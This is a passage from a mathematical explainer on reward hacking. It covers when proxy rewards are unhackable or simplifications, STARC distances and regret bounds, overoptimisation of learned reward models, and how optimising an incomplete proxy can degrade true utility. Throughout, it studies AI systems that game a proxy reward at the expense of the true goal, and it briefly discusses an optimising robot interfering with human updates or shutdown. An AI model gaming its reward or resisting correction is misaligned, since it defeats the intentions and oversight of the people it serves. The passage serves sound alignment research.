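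*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the omission a minor oversight, and for deterministic policies it hardly matters. Every policy's visit counts are a mixture of the deterministic policies' visit counts, so if the deterministic policies' counts lay on a line, all policies' counts would too. This can happen only with one state and two actions, because visit counts vary in |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

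### Proxies that only merge distinctions

Skalse and colleagues call R₂ a *simplification* of R₁ if it drops some of R₁'s distinctions between policies but adds none of its own. Precisely, for all policies π and π′ in the set:

- if J₁(π) < J₁(π′), then J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′);
- if J₁(π) = J₁(π′), then J₂(π) = J₂(π′).

At least one pair of policies must also tie under R₂ but not under R₁. A trivial reward can satisfy these conditions, so the interesting question is whether a *non-trivial* simplification exists.

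The deterministic cleaning robot shows the difference between simplification and unhackability. If the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is (1, 1.5, 2), the eight possible sets of rooms to clean all have different returns. The proxy (1, 1, 1) gives some of these sets equal returns but never reverses the order of two sets, so it is a simplification. If the true reward is instead (1, 1, 1), the proxy (1, 1, 0), which ignores the kitchen, is unhackable but not a simplification. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen have equal true returns, but the attic has a higher proxy return.

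Unlike unhackability, simplification is transitive, so a designer can apply it in steps. If B simplifies A and C simplifies B, then C simplifies A, since each step can only turn strict rankings between policies into ties. Two simplifications of the same reward function are also unhackable with each other. If either one ranks a policy strictly above another, the original reward does too, so the two can never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The earlier hackable pair (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) does not contradict this, because neither proxy is a simplification of (1, 1, 1).

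Designers cannot freely choose which policies a proxy treats as equally good. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer decides that the attic does not matter as long as the other two rooms are clean. Cleaning all three rooms must then have the same return as cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen. This forces the attic's reward to zero, so cleaning the attic also adds nothing when the rest of the house is dirty. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight options as the corners of a cube, which this change flattens into a square.

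### A test for simplifications

Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues tests whether a reward function has a non-trivial simplification on a finite policy set. In corrected form, the test has three steps:

1. Put policies with equal true returns into the same group.
2. Take the differences in visit counts between policies in the same group, and let *k* be the number of independent directions among them.
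3. Take the differences between *all* the policies in the set, and let *d* be the number of independent directions among those.

A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when k ≤ d − 2.

The number d counts the independent ways to vary a reward function that affect comparisons between policies. Each of the k independent ties that a simplification must preserve removes one of them, which leaves d − k. One of these is rescaling the true reward, which cannot create a new tie without making all the policies tie. A simplification needs at least one more, so that the reward can change until a new tie appears while the old ones remain. The argument then continues as in Theorem 2.

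The table applies the test to the examples so far. For the cleaning robot, the three-room lists again replace the visit counts, so the test covers only proxies that add up a reward for each room.

| Policy set | True reward | d | k | Is there a non-trivial simplification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state environment, four policies | (0, 3, 2, 2) | 2 | 0 | Yes, for example (0, 3, 2, 1) |
| Two-state environment, four policies | (0, 3, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | No |
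| Cleaning robot, eight options | (1, 1.5, 2) | 3 | 0 | Yes, for example (1, 1, 1) |
| Cleaning robot, eight options | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | No |
| Any two policies with different returns | Any | 1 | 0 | No |

The true reward (1, 1, 1) gives the same value to every single room and the same value to every pair of rooms. A simplification must preserve these ties, so it must reward all three rooms equally, which leaves only multiples of the original. The true reward therefore has no non-trivial simplification, although it has useful unhackable proxies such as (1, 1, 0).

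Many ties do not always make k large. Skalse and colleagues describe an obstacle that the system can get around in several ways without affecting its reward. If policies in different groups all face this obstacle, the same differences in visit counts appear in each group, and the test counts them only once.

The published version of Theorem 3 has a flaw similar to Theorem 2's. Instead of d, it uses the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors. This number is one higher because every policy's visit counts have the same positive sum, so the flat space containing them misses the origin. For the reward (0, 3, 2, 1) in the two-state environment, the published test compares k = 1 with 3 − 2 = 1 and wrongly implies that a simplification exists. This reward already gives "always go to 0" and "stay put" the same return. A simplification would have to add another tie, but Skalse and colleagues'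 own calculations show that making any three of the four policies tie forces the fourth to tie too.

Their Corollary 3 has the same error. As printed, it guarantees a non-trivial simplification whenever a finite set has at least two policies and no two have the same true return. This fails for a set of exactly two policies, because merging them makes the proxy trivial, and for any larger set whose visit counts lie on one line. The 2026 correction covers only Theorem 2, but the same condition also fixes the corollary. If all the true returns differ, then k = 0, and visit counts that do not lie on one line give d ≥ 2, so the test succeeds.

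### Which rankings can a reward produce?

There are 24 ways to rank the four deterministic policies of the two-state environment without ties. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that reward functions can produce only 12 of them. The reason is the equation from the first section. Write a and b for the returns of "always go to 0" and "always go to 1", p for "stay put" and w for "switch every time". Under every reward function,

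a + b = 1.5p + 0.5w.

This rules out the eight rankings in which both "always" policies are above both of the others or below both, and four more. One of the four is p < a < w < b. Subtracting p from every return leaves the equation true and makes p equal 0, so a + b must equal half of w. But a and w are now positive and b is greater than w, so a + b is too large. Swapping a and b, reversing the order, or doing both gives the other three.

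The geometry gives the same count. The visit counts of the four policies lie in a plane, and a reward function ranks them by how far each point lies along some direction. As the direction makes a full turn, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice, at opposite directions. In this environment no two pairs tie at the same direction, so there are 12 directions with ties and 12 strict rankings, one in each gap between neighbouring ties. Mathematicians have studied such rankings since Perrin's work of 1882, according to *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations* (2021).

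Each strict ranking therefore lies between two ties, which are its only non-trivial simplifications. The table lists the six rankings in which "always go to 1" beats "always go to 0", in the order they appear as the direction turns. The other six are the reversals of these and allow the same ties.

| Ranking, worst to best | Pairs that can tie without making all four tie |
|---|---|
| Stay put, always 0, always 1, switch | Always 0 and always 1; stay put and always 0 |
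| Always 0, stay put, always 1, switch | Stay put and always 0; always 1 and switch |
| Always 0, stay put, switch, always 1 | Always 1 and switch; stay put and switch |
| Always 0, switch, stay put, always 1 | Stay put and switch; always 0 and switch |
| Switch, always 0, stay put, always 1 | Always 0 and switch; stay put and always 1 |
| Switch, always 0, always 1, stay put | Stay put and always 1; always 0 and always 1 |

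Two policies that are neighbours in a ranking cannot always be made to tie. In the second row, "stay put" and "always go to 1" are neighbours. If they tie, so that p = b, the equation gives a = (p + w)/2. Since w is the highest return, a is then greater than p, so "always go to 0" rises above "stay put", which reverses their order.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, an earlier workshop paper by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), gives 24 as the number of rankings that a reward can produce. That figure includes the 12 rankings with a tie, and it equals the number of possible strict rankings only by coincidence.

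### Infinite sets with no open subset

Some policy sets are infinite but contain no open set, so neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 applies to them. Skalse and colleagues give two examples, which are easiest to picture with one state and three actions, A, B and C. If the actions' true returns are 2, 1 and 0, and their proxy returns are 1, 0 and 0, the proxy still ranks A highest but gives B and C the same return.

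If the system can either always choose A or mix B and C in any proportion, the proxy is a simplification. Every mixture of B and C has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of at most 1, and A beats them all under both rewards.

Now suppose the system can mix any two of the three actions. In the space of visit counts, these policies form the three sides of a triangle without its interior. Compare always choosing B with choosing A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise. Switching from B to the mixture raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.8, so the pair is hackable. The workshop paper notes that the only simplification on this set is the trivial one. (The later paper prints the same formula for both sets by mistake.)

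The two cases differ in the directions in which a change of policy can move the visit counts. A pair of rewards is hackable exactly when one of these directions raises one return and lowers the other. Lines between points on the sides of a triangle run in every direction within its plane, so any two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent are hackable, just as they would be on an open set. When the system can only choose A or mix B and C, the possible changes cover only some directions, so a proxy can disagree with the true reward in the missing directions and still be unhackable.

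We can use this criterion to check a given pair of rewards, but it does not show which infinite policy sets allow useful unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues describe their characterisation of infinite sets as incomplete.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which finite policy sets allow two environment models that are neither exploitable, equivalent nor trivial. It gives an example of a finite set that does not. There are two states, and in each of them one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. One policy always earns 1, one always earns 0, and a third earns 1 in only one of the states. Because the system starts in each state with probability one half, the third policy's return lies strictly between the other two whatever the transition probabilities. All environment models are therefore equivalent on this set, and no error in the transition probabilities can change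 the ranking of the policies. This means that no counterpart of Theorem 2 can hold for errors in the environment model.

### What does a finite policy set offer in practice?

Restricting the policies gives a designer some room for error. Suppose the true reward for staying in state 1 is 2, and the proxy can differ only in that reward. With only the four deterministic policies, any proxy value from 1 to 7/3 is safe, and any value strictly between those limits makes the proxy equivalent to the true reward. If the system can also act at random, only the exact value 2 is safe.

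The proxies that Theorem 2 adds are more fragile than the equivalent ones. When the true reward has no ties, they lie on the boundary between equivalent and hackable proxies. If the designer aims for 1 but sets the number to 0.99, "stay put" falls below "always go to 0" and the pair becomes hackable. Finding the boundary also requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies. The software that Skalse and colleagues released can list the simplifications of a ranking, but it needs that ranking, the environment and the policy set as inputs.

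It also matters which policies the proxy ties. A proxy reward of 1 for staying in state 1 ties the two worst policies and still ranks the best one first. A reward of 7/3 ties the two best instead, so a system that maximises the proxy may get a true return of 4.5 rather than 5.

The room for error shrinks as the policy set grows. If 100 policies have visit counts in a plane, each of the 4,950 pairs can tie twice as the reward direction turns through a full circle, which allows up to 9,900 strict rankings. With that many, each ranking would cover less than 0.04 degrees on average, compared with 30 degrees for the four policies above. The number of deterministic policies is finite but usually enormous. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

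In a sense, every policy set on a digital computer is finite, because a neural network stores its parameters with limited precision. Theorem 2 could therefore apply to almost any real system, but the policies would be so densely packed that the theorem's guarantee would have little value. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse explains that the result essentially relies on small changes to the true reward that leave it almost the same on the finite set, and calls it "unlikely to be very helpful in practice".

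Training can also involve policies that are not deterministic, because many algorithms adjust action probabilities gradually and try actions at random to learn. Suppose the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy is (0, 3, 2, 1), which is unhackable on the deterministic policies. A policy that always goes to state 0, except that from state 0 it moves to state 1 with probability 0.1, has a return of 1.57 under both rewards. Switching from "stay put" to this policy raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.57 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.57, so the proxy is hackable once this policy is allowed.

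A designer can still use a guarantee over a finite set of policies to compare finished policies, as long as the comparison covers exactly the policies the system might run. If training produces a stochastic policy and the designer makes it deterministic by always taking its most likely action, the guarantee applies to the deterministic version. That version may have a lower proxy return than the original, so the designer has to measure its return again.

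*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves unhackability only for the smallest possible comparison, between a reference policy and the policy that maximises the repaired proxy. The proxy is unhackable on this set if the maximising policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. This is useful for a finished system, but it guarantees nothing about the policies that training passes through or about what happens if training stops early.

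## How close must a proxy be to the true reward?

A hackable proxy can still be good enough if hacking it reduces the true return only slightly. The usual measure of this loss is *regret*, the difference between the best possible true return and the true return of the policy in use.

Suppose the proxy return and the true return differ by at most d for every policy. Let a be the best policy under the true reward and b the best under the proxy. Then

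J_true(b) ≥ J_proxy(b) − d ≥ J_proxy(a) − d ≥ J_true(a) − 2d.

The middle step holds because b has the highest proxy return, and the other two hold because each policy's returns differ by at most d. Maximising the proxy therefore gives a regret of at most 2d. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, the same argument works for any two policies where b's proxy return is at least as high as a's. Increasing the proxy return therefore never lowers the true return by more than 2d. The loss can equal 2d. For example, if two policies have true returns of 5 and 3, and both have a proxy return of 4, then d is 1 and choosing the worse policy lowers the true return by 2.

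A limit on the error in individual rewards also limits the regret. If the proxy is off by at most e for every state and action, the returns differ by at most e/(1 − γ), because the discounts sum to 1/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this gives d = 1 and a regret of at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 100.

The bound is often much too pessimistic because it counts differences that don't change how policies rank, such as doubling every reward. A small difference can also be misleading. If the cleaning robot's true reward is (0.001, 0.001, 0.001) and the proxy is its negative, the returns never differ by more than 0.006, but the proxy reverses every ranking. A useful measure of distance has to ignore harmless differences and compare any loss with how much the true return can vary between policies.

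### STARC distances

STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances with these properties. They rest on a result that Skalse and Abate proved in 2023: two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change. These are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and, if rewards depend on the next state, changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same. The distance is computed in three steps:

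1. Replace each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions related by potential shaping or by changes that leave expected rewards the same.
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero, to remove differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

There are several ways to carry out the first step. One is to choose any fixed policy and let V(s) be its expected return when it starts in state s. The standard version of the reward for taking action a in state s is then

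expected value of [R + γ · V(next state)] − V(s).

This is the gain from taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following the fixed policy from the start.

In the two-state environment, we use a fixed policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability. We list the rewards in the same order as before: stay in 0, move from 0 to 1, move from 1 to 0, stay in 1. For the rewards (0, 3, 2, 1), V is 3 in both states, and the standard version is (−1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5). The shaped rewards from the first section, (−0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 1.5), have the same standard version.

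Suppose the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy is (0, 3, 2, 1). The standard version of the true reward is (−1.625, 1.625, −0.125, 0.125). We divide each standard version by its length, which is 2.30 for the true reward and 2.24 for the proxy, and subtract one from the other. The resulting list has length 0.40. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) halves this length so that the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. The distance between the proxy and the true reward is therefore 0.20.

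The table compares five proxies for the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) when every policy is allowed. The "largest loss" is the biggest drop in true return that a change of policy can cause without lowering the proxy return. Both losses are percentages of the range of true returns, which runs from 1 to 5.

| Proxy | STARC distance | Largest loss | Loss from maximising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 2, 1.9) | 0.02 | 4% | 0% |
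| (0, 3, 2, 3) | 0.16 | 33% | 12.5% |
| (0, 3, 2, 1) | 0.20 | 37.5% | 0% |
| (0, 3, 2, 0) | 0.37 | 75% | 0% |
| (0, −3, −2, −2) | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, for example, "always go to 1" has a proxy return of 3 and a true return of 4.5. A policy that always leaves state 1, and leaves state 0 with probability 0.4, has a return of 3 under both rewards. Switching to it lowers the true return by 1.5, which is 37.5% of the range.

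### Upper and lower bounds on the loss

In the table, the largest loss is always between 1 and 2.1 times the distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that a relationship like this holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Let D be the STARC distance between the proxy and the true reward. There are positive constants L and U, which depend on the environment and the version of the distance but not on the two reward functions, such that:

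- If a policy π′ has at least as high a proxy return as π, then switching from π to π′ costs at most U · D · (max J_true − min J_true).
- Some such switch costs at least L · D · (max J_true − min J_true).

The upper bound follows from the 2d argument. If two standardised rewards are close, their returns are close for every policy, so switching policies without lowering the proxy return can't lower the standardised true return much. Undoing the normalisation makes the bound scale with the range of true returns.

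The proof of the lower bound builds on the geometric proof of Theorem 1. If the two rewards have different directions, there are two policies, a fixed distance apart in visit counts, that have equal proxy returns but different true returns. The difference in true returns grows with the angle between the directions, up to 90 degrees. Every STARC distance is roughly proportional to this angle. Later work uses the angle to decide when to stop training.

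Either bound is easy to satisfy alone. Setting the "distance" between any two different reward functions to 1 satisfies the upper bound, since no loss can exceed the whole range, but it rates (2, 2, 2) as bad a proxy for (1, 1, 1) as (−1, −1, −1). Setting every "distance" to 0 satisfies the lower bound but can't be used to identify a bad proxy. When both bounds hold, the distance is small if and only if the worst-case loss is small. Any two distances that satisfy both bounds are within constant factors of each other, so no alternative can improve on STARC by more than a constant factor.

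EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, satisfies neither bound. It doesn't use the probabilities of the next states, so rewards for impossible or irrelevant transitions can dominate the comparison. As a result, two reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders can have an EPIC distance close to zero. EPIC does have a different upper bound, on the loss relative to the size of the rewards, but rewards can be huge even when all policies have similar returns.

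The worst-case loss can be a poor guide to the loss from maximising the proxy. In the table, (0, 3, 2, 0) is more than twice as far from the true reward as (0, 3, 2, 3), but maximising it loses nothing, while maximising (0, 3, 2, 3) loses 12.5% of the range. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues measured how well various distances correlate with the regret of optimal policies. STARC did better than EPIC but was still far from perfect. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for the matching version of STARC and 0.873 for a version that measures length differently.

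Estimating the distance is harder in large environments. In a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, the same researchers estimated distances from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, when the real distance is 0. The error probably arises because the method adds up the absolute values of random errors. The estimates put four alternative rewards in the expected order, but calculating a regret bound requires the distance itself. Computing a distance also requires the true reward, so STARC is better suited to testing reward-learning methods on problems where the true reward is known than to certifying a proxy in use.

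Skalse and Abate used STARC to study *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The inference requires an assumption about how people act on their preferences, such as that they always choose the best action. They found that even a slightly wrong assumption can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

### Why low average error is not enough

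The bounds above require the proxy to be accurate everywhere, but developers who learn a reward function from data usually know only its average error on similar data. That average can be low even when the error is large in cases that are rare in the data, and maximising the proxy favours cases where it greatly overestimates the true reward.

Suppose a language model can give 10,000 responses to a prompt, all equally likely. The proxy scores 9,999 of them correctly, and the best of these has a true reward of 0.9. The remaining response has a true reward of 0, but the proxy scores it 1. The average squared error is only 0.0001, yet maximising the proxy selects this response and yields a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9.

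Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem with a *coverage coefficient*, which measures how well the responses of a base policy represent those of another policy π. For a single prompt,

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_base(y),

with the sum running over all responses y. The coefficient is 1 for the base policy itself. In the example, it is 100 for a policy that chooses evenly among 100 responses, and 10,000 for a policy that always gives the same one. If ε² is the proxy's average squared error over the base policy's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

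|J_proxy(π) − J_true(π)| ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

The proxy's estimate of the 100-response policy's return is therefore off by at most 0.1. For a policy that always gives the same response, the estimate can be off by 1, as it is when that response is the worthless one.

Huang and colleagues also proved that no method with access only to the base policy and the proxy can avoid this problem entirely. For any such method, and any C between 16 and the largest possible coverage coefficient, there is a true reward and a proxy with average squared error ε² for which the method falls short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most C by at least ¼√(C · ε²). With 10,000 equally likely responses and an average squared error of 0.0001, the shortfall can be at least 0.25.

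How close a method comes to this limit depends on how it handles poorly covered responses. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In the example, the worthless response has a 1% chance of appearing in the sample when N is 100 and a 63% chance when N is 10,000, so extra computation makes the result worse. Huang and colleagues designed a more cautious method that achieves the best possible regret in this setting and does not deteriorate as N grows. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves a related guarantee for rewards learned from human preferences. If the training method guards against overestimated rewards, the data need only cover the policy used for comparison, not every policy training might find.

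In tasks with many steps, the policy also affects which states the system reaches. As training raises the proxy return, the system may move to states that the data seldom contain, and the average error on the old data says little about the new ones. Suppose every state and action has a probability of at least m in the data, and the average absolute error is ε. No single error can exceed ε/m, because that error alone would push the average above ε. The 2d argument then gives

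regret ≤ 2ε / (m(1 − γ)).

For fixed data that cover every state and action, a small enough average error therefore guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, however small, there may be data for which it guarantees almost nothing. If a harmful policy relies on states and actions that are rare enough in the data, the proxy can overrate them enough to make that policy look best while barely changing the average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, is subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes, they measure regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst returns, much as the STARC bounds do.

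The positive guarantee is rarely practical. With a million state-action pairs, m is at most one millionth. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula guarantees regret below 1% of the maximum conceivable return only if the average error is below five billionths.

Average error can also make a proxy look worse than it is. If a reward model adds 5 to the score of every response to a certain prompt, its error is large, but the same response still scores highest. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract from each reward the average reward of the base policy's responses to the same prompt, much like the first step of STARC. Their paper, *Pointwise or Pairwise*, shows that a bound on the remaining error gives a bound on regret, which again depends on coverage.

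Lee and colleagues compare training a reward model on individual ratings with training it on the differences between ratings of two responses to the same prompt. If the ratings contain a prompt-specific term that the model cannot represent, the error bound for individual ratings includes a part that more data cannot remove. Taking differences cancels the prompt-specific term. But neither method is always better, because in linear models the differences can be harder to estimate accurately.

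### A safe horizon for errors in the environment model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a similar guarantee for a system that knows the true reward but plans with an imperfect model of the environment. The paper calls two environment models *e-exploitable* if one policy beats another by more than e under the first model and loses to it by more than e under the second. Setting e = 0 gives the original definition of exploitability.

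The guarantee depends on the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the system plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model error, meaning the largest amount by which the two models can disagree about the probability that an action leads to any given set of next states. The models are not e-exploitable, on any policy set, if the effective horizon is at most

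H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/δ)] / 2.

For e = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps.

The proof resembles the 2d argument. With an effective horizon of h, an earlier result by Lobel and Parr shows that a policy's returns under the two models differ by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

A reversal of more than e under both models requires the differences for the two policies to add up to more than 2e, which is impossible if B is at most e. For h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

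Safety is not guaranteed at any longer horizon, as the earlier example with a safe action and a risky action shows. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe policy has a return of 11 and the risky policy has a return of 10. A model that swaps the two actions reverses this difference of 1, and the difference is larger at any longer horizon.

The safe horizon grows slowly as the model improves. For e = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so planning 100 steps ahead requires a model error of about 0.0001. Errors in the reward accumulate more slowly. If each reward is off by at most 0.01, the same argument rules out reversals of more than 1 for effective horizons of up to 100 steps.

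The tolerance applies to both models at once, so a safe horizon does not limit the true loss to e. If the imperfect model rates two policies almost equally, the system may choose one whose true return is lower by more than 1. The 2d argument still limits the loss to 2.

### When is a loss a catastrophe?

Knowing a system's regret exactly is not enough to determine whether the system does harm. Suppose the best possible return is 10, the worst is −90, and the system's policy has a return of 0. Its regret is only 10% of the range. The system helps a great deal if the return without it would have been −20, but it does harm if that return would have been 5.

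*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes the same objection, that we cannot tell from hackability whether the trained policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. It proposes two new points of comparison. The *baseline value* is the expected true return if nobody deploys the system, and anything lower counts as harm. The *orthogonal value* is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, the sequence comes from the simplest probability distribution, the one with the shortest computer program, and is independent of the true reward.

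Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a system with a return of 70 is 0.3-catastrophic. Roughly speaking, it has undone 30% of the benefits that people had built up or could expect.

The paper illustrates the orthogonal value with Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A designer who has spent a long time building a city deploys an AI system to help. A very short program can describe a world of random blocks or one filled with air, but not a city, so the orthogonal value is the value of a world without the city. The worst possible value would be lower, and for a designer who fears spiders, it might be the value of a world with a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. The paper doesn't use the worst case as its point of comparison because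 the usual concern about misaligned AI is that it pursues some other goal and causes a disaster as a by-product, not that it sets out to do the opposite of what people want.

The definition can rate a system as partly catastrophic even if it destroys nothing. In the paper's grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the favourable starting state, and the rest from improvements that people are expected to make later. A system that kept the starting state exactly as it was would prevent those improvements, making it about 0.47-catastrophic. The definition also averages over the designer's uncertainty, so a design with a 1% chance of reducing everything to the orthogonal value, and otherwise no effect, is only 0.01-catastrophic.

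## What happens when the proxy leaves out something that matters?

A proxy can be accurate about everything it measures and still leave out something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, showed in a model that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes the true outcome arbitrarily bad.

Their model describes the state of the world by a list of *attributes*, numbers that measure things people value. A human's *true utility* U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one, and the robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

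Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, which can add up to at most 10. True utility is log a + log b, using natural logarithms, and the proxy is log a. The robot starts at (1, 1).

| State (a, b) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| (9.5, 0.5) | 2.25 | 1.56 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 2.30 | −2.30 |

At first the robot can raise a without touching b, because only 2 of the 10 units are in use. After (9, 1), every further gain in a has to come out of b. The proxy can rise by only another 0.11, but true utility falls below any number as b approaches zero. The best feasible state is (5, 5), with a true utility of 3.22. (A separate, geometric argument explains why true return can rise and then fall in Markov decision processes.)

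### Which condition does the work?

Theorem 2 of the paper covers any proxy that is continuous, rises strictly with the attributes it includes and omits at least one. Optimising it eventually drives true utility down to any chosen level u, or lower, under two conditions:

- For every u, the feasible states with a true utility of at least u form a *compact* set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
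- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Compactness ensures that gains in the rewarded attributes cannot make up for losses elsewhere indefinitely. In the example, true utility is at least 0 only if a times b is at least 1, and the highest feasible a among such states is about 9.90. If the robot pushes a any higher, true utility falls below 0. Similarly, in the general proof, some state has the highest proxy among those with true utility of at least u. Trading away a little more of an omitted attribute raises the proxy further, so true utility must fall below u. If true utility were a + b instead, the feasible states with true utility of at least 0 would form an endless strip, which is not compact. The robot would raise true utility to 10 and keep it there, however far b fell.

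The second condition determines how bad the outcome can get. If b cannot fall below 0.5, the robot finishes at (9.5, 0.5) with a true utility of 1.56, which is still higher than its starting utility.

The robot lowers b because of an assumption in the resource limit, not because of either condition. The assumption is that C rises with *every* attribute, so lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources that the robot can use to raise a rewarded one. This implies the paper's Theorem 1, which states that if the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor.

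The paper's example is a content recommendation system. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with a true utility of 18. If it raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers diversity and well-being equally, true utility rises to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as an instance of Theorem 2, but true utility stops falling at 14.1, because pushing diversity or well-being below zero makes its square larger and leaves less of the 100 for revenue and engagement.

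### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to make an incomplete proxy useful. The simplest is to forbid side effects. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy is the true utility function with those values filled in, then the proxy and true utility are equal in every state the robot can reach. In the example, the robot goes from (1, 1) to (9, 1) and stops. However, the robot must avoid affecting attributes that nobody has told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

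The human can instead inspect the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, and the best response is to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an *efficient* robot, which never changes attributes more than a given proxy score requires. The path in the table is efficient, but going from (1, 1) to (5, 0.5) would not be, since (5, 1) has the same proxy score.

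If the robot is efficient, the human should reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the true utility gained per unit of resource. Theorem 3 guarantees that, close enough to the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility. At (9, 1), the sensitivity is about 1/9 for a and 1 for b, so the human should switch the proxy to log b. The robot then moves resources back from a to b, and true utility rises until the sensitivities are equal at (5, 5).

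The updates have to be frequent relative to the robot's speed. If the robot moves one unit between inspections, the human can stop it at (5, 5). If it moves 8.9 units, it overshoots to (0.1, 9.9), and true utility is back to about 0.

The guarantee also fails when the most sensitive attributes tie and the proxy can't include them all. Add a third attribute c, with true utility log a + log b + log c and a total of 10, and suppose the current state is (1, 1, 8). A proxy that rewards only a may lead the robot to take resources from b, even though c has far more. Combining both methods solves this problem. At each update, the human rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. The robot might first move to (4.5, 1, 4.5), then shift resources into b, and continue towards equal shares. The paper proves that this process converges to the best feasible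 state if U is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that marginal returns diminish and marginal costs don't fall.

All these schedules require the human to know how much each attribute matters in the current state, including attributes the proxy omits. They also require the robot not to interfere with the updates.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a lower bound on how much information a proxy that is never updated must contain about the true reward if a highly capable system is to optimise it safely. The bound is inversely proportional to the chance that such a system could bring about any particular outcome, because a designer who cannot predict which outcomes will be attainable has to rank many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues consider the required amount prohibitive, but it depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose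 the best reward is 1, safety requires an average reward of 0.5, optimising an unrelated objective gives about 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The bound is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes, which is far from prohibitive. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so feedback on one outcome gives no information about another. A second version allows feedback to generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not at all between groups.

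### The economics of unmeasured work

Economists had already studied incomplete measures in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks at some personal cost. Suppose the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, and measures it exactly. The best pay per unit of measured effort is

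α = B₁ − B₂ · k,

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the effort that the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. If both benefits are 1 and k is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If k is 1, the best rate is zero, because every gain on the measured task causes an equal loss on the other.

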